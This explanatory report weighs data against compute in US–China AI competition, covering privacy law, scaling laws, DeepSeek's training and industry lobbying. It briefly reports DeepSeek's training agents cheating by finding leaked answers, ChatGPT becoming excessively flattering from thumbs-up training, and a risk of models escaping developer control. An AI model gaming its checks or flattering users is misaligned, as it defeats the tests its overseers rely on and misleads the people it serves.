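China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires companies to have consent or another listed legal basis for using personal data. Companies can use information that people have already made public, within reasonable limits. The most serious violations can cost a company up to 5% of its previous year's revenue. Rules for generative AI that took effect in August 2023 also require companies to get training data from lawful sources and respect copyright. A 2024 technical standard calls for giving users an easy way to opt out of having their inputs used for training.

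The law also limits what companies can send to other countries. Rules from March 2024 set the requirements according to how many people's data a company has sent since January 1 of the current year:

| Personal data sent abroad | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data on fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three special procedures below |
| Ordinary data on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract filed with regulators, or certification |
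| Ordinary data on more than 1 million people, or sensitive data on at least 10,000 | A government security assessment |

The rules exempt some data, such as data needed to book a hotel abroad, and are stricter for data that the government classifies as "important". A million people is only 0.1% of the users of a service with a billion, so Tencent would almost certainly need a security assessment to train on Chinese users' personal data with rented chips in Malaysia. It could send public web text without one, so the limits restrict the use of private data abroad more than they prevent training there.

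The United States has no general federal privacy law, so most limits on companies' use of personal data come from state laws, companies' own promises and the Federal Trade Commission's power to punish deception. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has also banned or restricted many transactions that would give Chinese companies large amounts of Americans' sensitive data, such as health records, precise locations and genetic information.

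In January 2026, a new joint venture took over protecting American users' TikTok data, which it keeps in Oracle's cloud. ByteDance no longer directly controls the data and kept just under 20% of the venture. TikTok's worldwide audience is therefore a poor guide to what data ByteDance can train on in China.

### The Chinese state as a holder

Governments also hold records that no company could collect itself. In the United States, federal court decisions, patents and most reports by federal agencies are free of copyright, so developers in any country can copy them. Tax and medical records are confidential, and a company needs specific legal authority to use them. Federal agencies also hold large scientific datasets.

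China's government treats data as an economic resource that it can direct toward companies. It set up the National Data Administration in 2023. The agency's plan for 2024 to 2026 promotes the use of data in 12 fields, including manufacturing, transport, finance and health. Local governments can authorize a company to process public records and sell products based on them, while the records stay under government control. The agency coordinates these programs, but hospitals, police forces and city governments hold most of the records. No public list shows which AI developers have access to which records.

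Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) cites his remark in its study of how government data affects companies. Li did not explain what the percentage measured, so it is better evidence of how officials see the state's position than of how much of the data the state holds.

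Beraja and colleagues studied facial recognition, which needs many images of the same faces from different angles. Chinese police collect these with street cameras and hire companies to process them. One police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million facial images. A company with access to such images can use them, or the software it trains on them, to build products for shops and other private customers.

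The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese companies working on facial recognition and matched them with almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They focused on companies whose first contract came from a public security agency. They called a contract "data-rich" if the agency's area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median when the agency awarded it. Of these companies, 387 had a data-rich first contract and 532 had a "data-scarce" one.

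Beraja and colleagues measured how each company's software output changed after its first government contract, then compared the change between the two groups. Both groups gained a government customer, money and a reputation, but one probably gained much more data. Comparing companies with and without contracts would have been misleading, because better companies win more contracts.

Three years after a data-scarce contract, companies had registered about 5.8 more commercial products than just before it, after adjustment for trends that affected all companies. With a data-rich contract, the increase was

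5.8 + 1.9 = 7.7 products

The estimated effect of richer data is 1.9 extra products, equal to 20.2% of what these companies had produced before their contracts. The study's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.9 products, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The estimate was 1.0 products after one year, fell to 0.5 after 18 months and then rose again.

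Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more products for government customers, which the study describes as a 51.9% increase. Extra work for the police therefore did not crowd out the companies' commercial work.

The most likely source of error is that stronger companies won the data-rich contracts. Before their first contract, these companies had more capital on average ($35.3 million, compared with $19.9 million for the others) and had already registered more software. But the two groups' output was not diverging before the contracts, and adjusting for company age, funding and earlier output barely changed the result. Leaving out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai also made little difference, as did looking only at companies that won their first contract outside their home province.

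The researchers could not see what data each company received, so they inferred it from the number of cameras, which may also reflect how much the local police knew about buying technology. The neural network they used to sort products into commercial and government software matched human labels only 72% of the time, though setting a higher confidence threshold did not change the result. Product counts are a poor measure of quality, but the effect also appeared for video-analysis software, which needs the most data.

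Beraja and colleagues concluded that the data itself, or the software trained on it, was an important part of what companies gained from data-rich contracts. Companies also produced more software for storing and moving data after these contracts, so some of the gain may have come from learning to handle large datasets, which they could have done with any data. But when the researchers adjusted for how much each company was likely to benefit from that experience, the effect on commercial products stayed almost the same.

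The study covers facial recognition, a field in which the government had by far the best data, and it ends before chatbots became popular. Language models can learn from public text, so government records would probably give their developers a smaller advantage, except in fields such as medicine where the useful records are private. Government agencies also have some leverage over facial recognition companies because they control access to the data. A police force can stop supplying video when a contract ends, though the company may keep the software it has already trained.

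## Judging whether data or computing matters more

In 2018 many people expected data to decide the AI competition between the United States and China. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, argued that year in his book *AI Superpowers* that the main discoveries behind deep learning were already public, so the advantage would go to countries with capable engineers, determined entrepreneurs and the most data. He compared China's position in data to Saudi Arabia's in oil, because people in China paid, ordered meals and hired bicycles by phone, which gave companies detailed records.

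Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, was more cautious. His report that year, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, scored both countries on four drivers of AI progress. Each score is a country's average share of the world total, in percent, on one or more measures:

| Driver | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
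| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI sector | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | 17 | 33 |

China led only in data, which Ding measured by counting mobile phone users because he lacked comparable figures for data itself. Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, thought data mattered so much that China's lead would outweigh its other weaknesses. For the two countries to tie, data would need a weight *w* relative to each other driver such that

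w × (20.0 − 5.5) = (46.2 − 5.8) + (37.3 − 16.8) + (41.1 − 25.9)

w ≈ 5.2

Ding doubted that data would stay so important, since future methods might need less ready-made data. He also warned that China's closed internet could cut its companies off from data that others shared. MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank, later argued that the value of data has five dimensions and that the United States leads on some of them, according to the South China Morning Post's *Think China’s data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*

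Lee's claim has held up best for facial recognition, where Beraja and colleagues found that police data helped Chinese companies develop more products. It has held up less well for language models, which learn mostly from public web pages. Anyone can copy these pages, and far more of them are in English than in Chinese. Lee's own AI company, 01.AI, had given up training very large models by 2025 because of the cost.

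Ding was right that hardware was the weakest of China's four AI drivers, but he weighted all four equally and so probably understated how much hardware would matter. He also judged Chinese research to be short of fundamental innovation, a view that is harder to defend since DeepSeek's recent work.

### How much text a chip fleet can use

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters to find the best mix. Earlier research had suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and the text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2.

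"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and beat it on a wide range of tests.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

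loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the error that even a perfect model would make. A larger model reduces the N term, and more text reduces the D term. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found errors in this fit. Its corrected fit has both exponents close to 0.35 and supports the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

The formula gives a rough idea of how far compute can make up for missing text. With both exponents at 0.35, the two parts are equal at the best mix. Halving the text raises the D part by 27%, so the N part must fall by 27% to compensate. That takes 2.5 times as many parameters, but each one now processes half as many tokens:

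2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 times the compute

The best mix of model size and training text reaches a given loss with the least compute. With a quarter of that text, reaching the same loss takes about four times the compute, and with less than about a seventh, no model is large enough to reach it. A shortage of compute is harder to get around, because more text of the same quality can't lower the minimum compute needed, although better text or better methods can. The exact numbers are uncertain for today's largest models, which are far bigger than those in the experiments.

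Suppose a developer uses 1 million H100e for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed:

10⁶ × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × (7.78 × 10⁶ seconds) × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

At 20 tokens per parameter, training takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, so

N = √(6.2 × 10²⁷ ÷ 120) ≈ 7 trillion parameters

D = 20 × 7 trillion ≈ 140 trillion tokens

The 40% is optimistic for 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek's disclosures imply that its V3 model ran at about 17%. At that rate, the same fleet would need about 92 trillion tokens.

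### Whether public text is running out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The model in the example would need almost half of the 300 trillion. The paper projects that if current trends continue, developers will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they train models on more text than the 20-to-1 rule suggests.

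Most developers now do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. The model in the earlier example has 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. With the same training compute, the rule would give about 230 billion parameters and 4.6 trillion tokens. The larger model would probably predict text slightly better, but it would need over three times as much compute for each token it wrote.

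Many developers also build mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is about 21 training tokens per parameter, but about 670 per active parameter. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so a small fleet of chips can train such a model on a great deal of text.

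The amount of compute needed to use up 300 trillion tokens therefore depends heavily on how developers train:

| Training practice | Tokens per active parameter | Training FLOP | H100e needed for 90 days at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues' rule | 20 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 4.4 million |
| The 70-billion-parameter example | 214 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 410,000 |
| V4-Pro | 673 | 8.0 × 10²⁶ | 130,000 |

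OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Patel estimated that leading developers use a tenth of their computing power to develop their final models. If OpenAI did the same, it had enough computing power to train on the whole stock of public text at V4-Pro's ratio, but not at the other two. Public text is therefore becoming a limit for the largest developers, but it does not set a fixed date at which progress stops, because developers can also repeat good text a few times with little loss of benefit, or train on images and video.

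### Making more data with compute

Developers can also train on synthetic data, but it works poorly when it only rephrases what a model could already learn elsewhere. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek kept low-quality machine translations and text generated by weaker models out of the 45 trillion tokens it used in the main stage of training. It considers such material hidden duplication that can do harm over a long training run.

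Synthetic data works much better when a computer can check it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. DeepSeek builds each task from a problem, a simulated working environment and a way to check the answer. For programming tasks, some AI agents choose a public code project and design the task, while others set up the software, attempt a solution, look for flaws and make repairs. DeepSeek says it used no new algorithms in this later stage of training and attributes "essentially all" of the resulting improvement to better synthetic tasks and environments.

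Reinforcement learning lets developers make up for part of the data shortage by using more chips. DeepSeek ran millions of simulated computers at once, and its results kept improving as it used more compute. The weak point is checking the work, since DeepSeek's agents often tried to cheat, for example by finding leaked answers on servers that supply software packages. Tasks that can't be checked reliably, such as judging whether legal advice is wise, are much harder to produce this way.

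Human experts can supply some of those tasks and write the standards for grading them. One expert task can produce a lot of training data. Suppose an expert paid $85 an hour spends two hours on a problem, for a total of $170. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at it of 50,000 tokens each, it writes 50 million tokens. Franzen (2026), covering the launch of V4.1-Flash for VentureBeat, reports that DeepSeek charges $0.60 per million output tokens outside peak hours. The attempts would cost $30 at that price, or $1,250 with a frontier model at $25 per million. The expert would therefore cost more than the computing with DeepSeek, but less with the frontier model.

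Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, needs much less data and computing power. *OriGent* (2026) describes an agent for hardware engineering that learned from V4.1-Flash. The researchers gave V4.1-Flash 8,861 tasks, and it solved 8,607. After filtering, they trained the agent on about 1.07 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of a percent of a 15-trillion-token training set. Distillation mainly passes on abilities the stronger model already has, so it helps developers who are behind catch up more than it helps anyone take the lead.

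Companies can also distill a rival's model without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek later said that its web data contained some text generated by OpenAI's models but that it had not deliberately copied the models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. At 7,000 tokens each, those would come to about 1 billion tokens, roughly what the OriGent researchers used. That much data could help with particular skills, but it is far too little to replace the main stage of training. Outsiders can't tell how much any of the three companies gained.

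### How far DeepSeek's efficiency replaces compute

DeepSeek is the best test of whether better methods can make up for fewer chips, because it publishes unusually detailed reports. The compute in this table is six times the active parameters times the tokens, and covers only the main stage of training:

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
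| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 (preview) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 (preview) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

According to The Decoder, DeepSeek built every model between V3 and V4, including its reasoning model R1, on V3's design. The improvements in that period therefore came largely from further training. V4 and V4.1 also changed the design so that the models use less computing and memory on long documents.

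V4.1-Flash took about 30% more compute than V3 and less than half as much as V4-Pro, but it does better than V4-Pro on many tasks. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, it solved 74.2% of tasks, compared with 62.7% for V4-Pro. DeepSeek began phasing out V4-Pro and redirecting its users to the smaller V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026). Efficiency gains helped less with factual knowledge. Before the later stages of training, V4-Pro answered 55.2% of short factual questions correctly and V4.1-Flash 42.3%, probably because a model with more parameters can store more facts.

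The comparison with American models is also mixed. V4.1-Flash matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE but scored 31.2% to Opus 5's 51.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. DeepSeek tested V4.1-Flash itself and acknowledges that the model still trails the best American models on the hardest problems. Franzen reports that early outside evidence was stronger for the model's value for money than for a clear lead in ability.

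The cost of V3 is the most quoted evidence for DeepSeek's efficiency, and it is easily misread. Training took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800 chips, which comes to $5.6 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek published this dollar figure in its V3 report, though a fact-check in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) wrongly calls it an outside estimate. DeepSeek noted that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the full price of buying the chips. DeepSeek later disclosed a further $294,000 for R1, which covers only the additional training on top of V3.

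*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. If so, developing V3 took at least $28 million of compute. At V3's cost per FLOP, the main training would have cost about $16 million for V4-Pro and about $7 million for V4.1-Flash. Neither figure includes reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek has expanded greatly, so part of the apparent saving is compute that moved to a later stage. Failed runs also add to development costs. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that relying on Chinese chips probably caused a failed run that delayed V4 by months.

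DeepSeek's time lag gives a rough measure of how much efficiency achieves. In its V4 report, the company put itself about three to six months behind the best models at reasoning. Patel estimated that Anthropic would have at least 25 times as much computing power as most leading Chinese developers by the end of 2026. If a developer's compute grows fourfold each year, as Anthropic's spending has, catching up by a factor of 25 takes

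log 25 ÷ log 4 ≈ 2.3 years

DeepSeek's lag was much shorter than that. Better methods, published research and perhaps copying seem to have made up for most of its disadvantage in compute. But the comparison overstates that disadvantage, because large developers use little of their compute for any one model.

A developer with more chips keeps its advantage when a rival finds more efficient methods, because it can use those methods too. DeepSeek publishes many of its own, so a developer with 25 times as many chips can adopt them and train a larger model or run more experiments. Marty and Warin argue that data and compute, rather than talent or new designs, have become the decisive assets in generative AI. DeepSeek's record suggests that they underrate talent, at least for a company trying to stay close to the leaders. Taking the lead is harder, and DeepSeek itself expects further progress to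 require more data, larger models and more reinforcement learning.

### Whether more users make a better product

Access to public web text doesn't refute Lee's argument about user data. If every user makes a product better, and a better product attracts more users, the largest company could keep its lead even when rivals have plenty of chips. The faster the benefit of additional data shrinks, the weaker this effect is.

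Search engines provide the best evidence. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, found little sign that results became less accurate when search companies kept users' records for less time. Klein and colleagues (2022), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, kept a small search engine's algorithm the same and varied how much data it could use. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's, and the remaining difference came from less popular searches.

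Simple statistics explain the pattern. Suppose half of all people prefer one result, and a search engine estimates that share from clicks. The typical error is √(0.25 ÷ number of clicks). Google gets about 16 times as much data as Bing:

| Search | Bing's clicks | Bing's error | Google's clicks | Google's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 160,000 | 0.1 points |
| Rare | 10 | 16 points | 160 | 4 points |

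Google's extra data greatly improves results for rare searches but makes no noticeable difference to common ones. Better results may still not win many users. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's records to estimate that giving Bing access to Google's search data would have only a limited effect on market shares. Habit and people's beliefs about quality mattered more.

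The evidence for AI assistants is thinner, but it suggests that a small amount of well-chosen user data can help a lot. In 2022 OpenAI trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to follow instructions, using human ratings of answers and tens of thousands of prompts, many from its customers. Human judges preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. DeepSeek collects work sessions from employees and partner companies and keeps mainly those that are complex or in which its model did badly. A developer working this way needs enough users to reveal the model's weaknesses, but a billion users would mostly reveal the same ones.

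A very large flow of feedback can still be useful for a narrow product. The coding tool Cursor, whose autocomplete handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025, retrained the autocomplete using programmers' reactions to its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor did not report how much of this improvement a tenth of the data would have produced. Feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

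### Finding the real constraint

A data pool is the real constraint when a developer with twice as many chips would still lack examples that it can't copy, buy, or generate and check. A chip fleet is the constraint when the developer already has more useful text and tasks than it can process. To apply the rule, estimate how many tokens the fleet could train on, compare that with the supply, and ask whether a computer can verify new examples:

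| Case | Supply of data | Effect of doubling the chips | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's general models | It has used 45 trillion tokens, and about 300 trillion are public | Larger models and more reinforcement learning | Chips |
| Programming agents | Public code, with tests that check the answers | More tasks and attempts | Chips |
| The largest American general models | Close to the whole public stock under some training practices | Some gain, mainly from tasks a computer can check | Moving from text toward checkable tasks |
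| Rare web searches | Mostly Google's | Little | Data |
| Facial recognition for Chinese police in the 2010s | Mostly held by the police | Little | Data |
| Predicting patients' long-term health | Private hospital records | Little, because checking a prediction takes years | Data |

Whether data or computing matters more can change when a new method makes it possible to check more examples, or when a court or government opens a pool of data to others. For example, if Google has to share its search records, a rival that receives them may then lack the chips to make full use of them.

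## Tracing company influence on AI rules in the United States

A four-step test helps to show whether a company's chips and data changed an AI rule:

1. Record what the company asked for, using a document from before the decision.
2. Compare the rule's text before and after the request.
3. Look for other causes, such as an election, an accident or other groups that asked for the same change.
4. Check whether organizations with money but no compute got the same result.

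The second step can also be applied to many rules at once. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared about 30 federal rules with almost 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted.

### The test applied to one California bill

SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In July of that year Anthropic sent the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, a letter asking for changes. Wiener amended the bill in August:

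| Anthropic's request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize developers for harm, not for poor precautions alone | The state could sue over poor precautions before any disaster | The state could seek a court order beforehand, but penalties required harm or an imminent threat |
| No new regulatory agency | A new Frontier Model Division | No new division, but a board inside an existing agency |

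The changes closely match the requests, and Wiener said he was responding to Anthropic and others in the industry. Other critics had raised some of the same objections, so the changes can't be attributed to Anthropic alone.

Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta, three of the largest users of compute, had opposed it, but so had Y Combinator, which invests in startups and trains no frontier models. Compute therefore explains little about the veto. Organizations didn't need much compute to propose legislation either, since nonprofits had sponsored the bill. Compute may explain more about the amendments, since Anthropic could describe from experience how a developer tests its models.

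### What policy experts say about capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. They asked which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were trying to influence policy and how. These were the most common answers about how:

| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
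| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and similar efforts to persuade | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |

Seventeen interviews can identify channels of influence worth investigating, but they can't measure how much each channel changes policy. An expert who notices a company's lobbying may overestimate its effect. Agenda-setting is especially hard to check with the four-step test because it can keep a proposal from being written.

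Most of these experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. Many politicians who accuse AI companies of capture worry instead that large companies want strict rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this second worry, arguing that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out and have more often taken advantage of existing rules. But the paper appeared before Anthropic began asking for much stricter federal rules in 2026, so this pattern may not hold for frontier developers.

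### Lobbying and election money

Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. Lobbying spending is a poor indicator of how much compute a company owns, since Google owns roughly twice as much as Meta but spent less on lobbying.

The industry has spent much more on elections, mostly through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says the AI super PACs that OpenAI's backers support want to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them. An opposing network,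 Public First, supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

The two networks together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes an analysis in The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Of this, $21.3 million, or 42%, went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's main AI safety law and was running for Congress. Bores lost in June. His loss may discourage other lawmakers from writing similar bills, but the spending did not lead to the repeal of his law, and Bores said it "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

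The networks were more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported lost, as did the South Carolina candidate they spent the most on in the general election. Win rates are weak evidence of influence because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who would have won without its help.

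The cryptocurrency industry offers a comparison for the test's last step. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, and in July 2025 Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. Fairshake's backers did not need AI compute for this, and Leading the Future copied much of Fairshake's approach. The AI industry has had less success with Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, although several of the biggest AI companies and investors favored overriding those laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, but states kept passing them.

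Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation has largely stalled. That is a success for companies that want no new rules and a failure for those that want a national law to replace state laws. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for AI legislation. AI executives may also be less welcome in Washington than they were. Curi (2026) writes in *Washington's message to AI execs* that they are becoming a serious political liability.

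### Expertise, safety policies and access to models

Lawmakers who know little about a technology often ask the companies that build it for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely when an industry changes quickly, knows much more than its regulators and concentrates resources in a few companies. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. Compute matters more directly when companies inform lawmakers than when they lobby them, because only a company that trains the largest models can learn certain things about them firsthand.

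Company safety policies can also become the basis for laws. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would use as its models became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies. In September 2025 California's SB 53 required large frontier developers to publish such a policy and follow it. Anthropic had supported the bill and already met many of its requirements.

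This is not clear evidence of company influence, because governments had pushed companies in the same direction. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety policies. Nonprofits sponsored SB 53, and its text drew on a report by academics whom Newsom had appointed after he vetoed SB 1047. Companies have the most influence after the law's passage, because it leaves much of each policy's content to the developer. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that dropped an earlier promise to hold back more capable models until it had adequate safeguards. A developer covered by SB 53 can make such a change if it publishes the new version and explains why.

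Companies also have influence through their control of access to unreleased models. The Commerce Department's AI testing center examines models under voluntary agreements with developers. Because developers can refuse access, they can negotiate over what the testers see, when they see it and what they may publish.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers host outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Seventeen days later, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommended similar steps across the industry, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The accord matches his request, but his influence is hard to isolate because the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX had supported his call, and a summer of incidents with AI systems had put pressure on the government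 to act. The accord is voluntary, and eleven weeks after Amodei's proposal, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws or real enforcement.

### Compute thresholds

Several laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover:

| Rule | Training compute | Additional company test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the full duties | Publish a safety policy; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
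| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Test for and reduce major risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |

In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer can dispute this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

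At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 146 days

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. If it had used them all for one training run, it would have needed

146 days × 10,000 ÷ 1.74 million ≈ 0.84 days, or about 20 hours

With 16-bit arithmetic, both times would double. SpaceXAI, which had the smallest fleet of the five American frontier developers, could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two and a half days. Four H100s would need about 1,000 years, and a typical university team has four older, slower chips. The American thresholds therefore leave out academic researchers and most startups, while all five frontier developers can easily cross them.

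The thresholds also leave out some capable models. The main training stage of DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the American threshold of 10²⁶ and just under the European one, though later stages may have taken the total above the European threshold. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 models were only three to six months behind the best models at reasoning. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $60 million in compute at the $1.70 per H100e-hour that OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which used thresholds of both 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in cost, he warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

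A compute threshold gives regulators a short list of companies to consult. Those companies have the best information about what the rules would cost and whether they would work, but they also have the strongest interest in the outcome. Similarly, about 1,000 people took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but the companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the drafters.

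New York's RAISE Act was weakened before it became law, but the changes to its text don't show who was responsible. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to lower the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and drop the ban on release. Technology companies and investors had campaigned against the stricter version, and the changes fit the industry's requests. But at least two other causes could also explain them. Hochul wanted the law to match California's, and President Trump had just threatened states with lawsuits over their AI rules.

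### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, called for giving the government legal authority to block dangerous models. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that Anthropic wanted the thresholds reviewed yearly and eventually replaced with measures of what a model can do, because the compute needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall.

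On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), which summarizes Politico's report, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

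The draft differed from what Anthropic had asked for in June and from what Amodei would propose in November:

| Issue | June framework | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Qualified, without financial ties to the developer; a system to rate and assign them | Register with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them if payment doesn't depend on results | Government agencies or licensed outside companies |
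| Blocking a model | The government can block or deter its release | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | An agency can also stop training, under a defined process |
| State safety laws | Congress should override them only with an equally strong federal law | Overrides state laws on frontier AI, with exceptions such as child safety | States should mostly be free to go further |

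In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to meet standards and hold licenses, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

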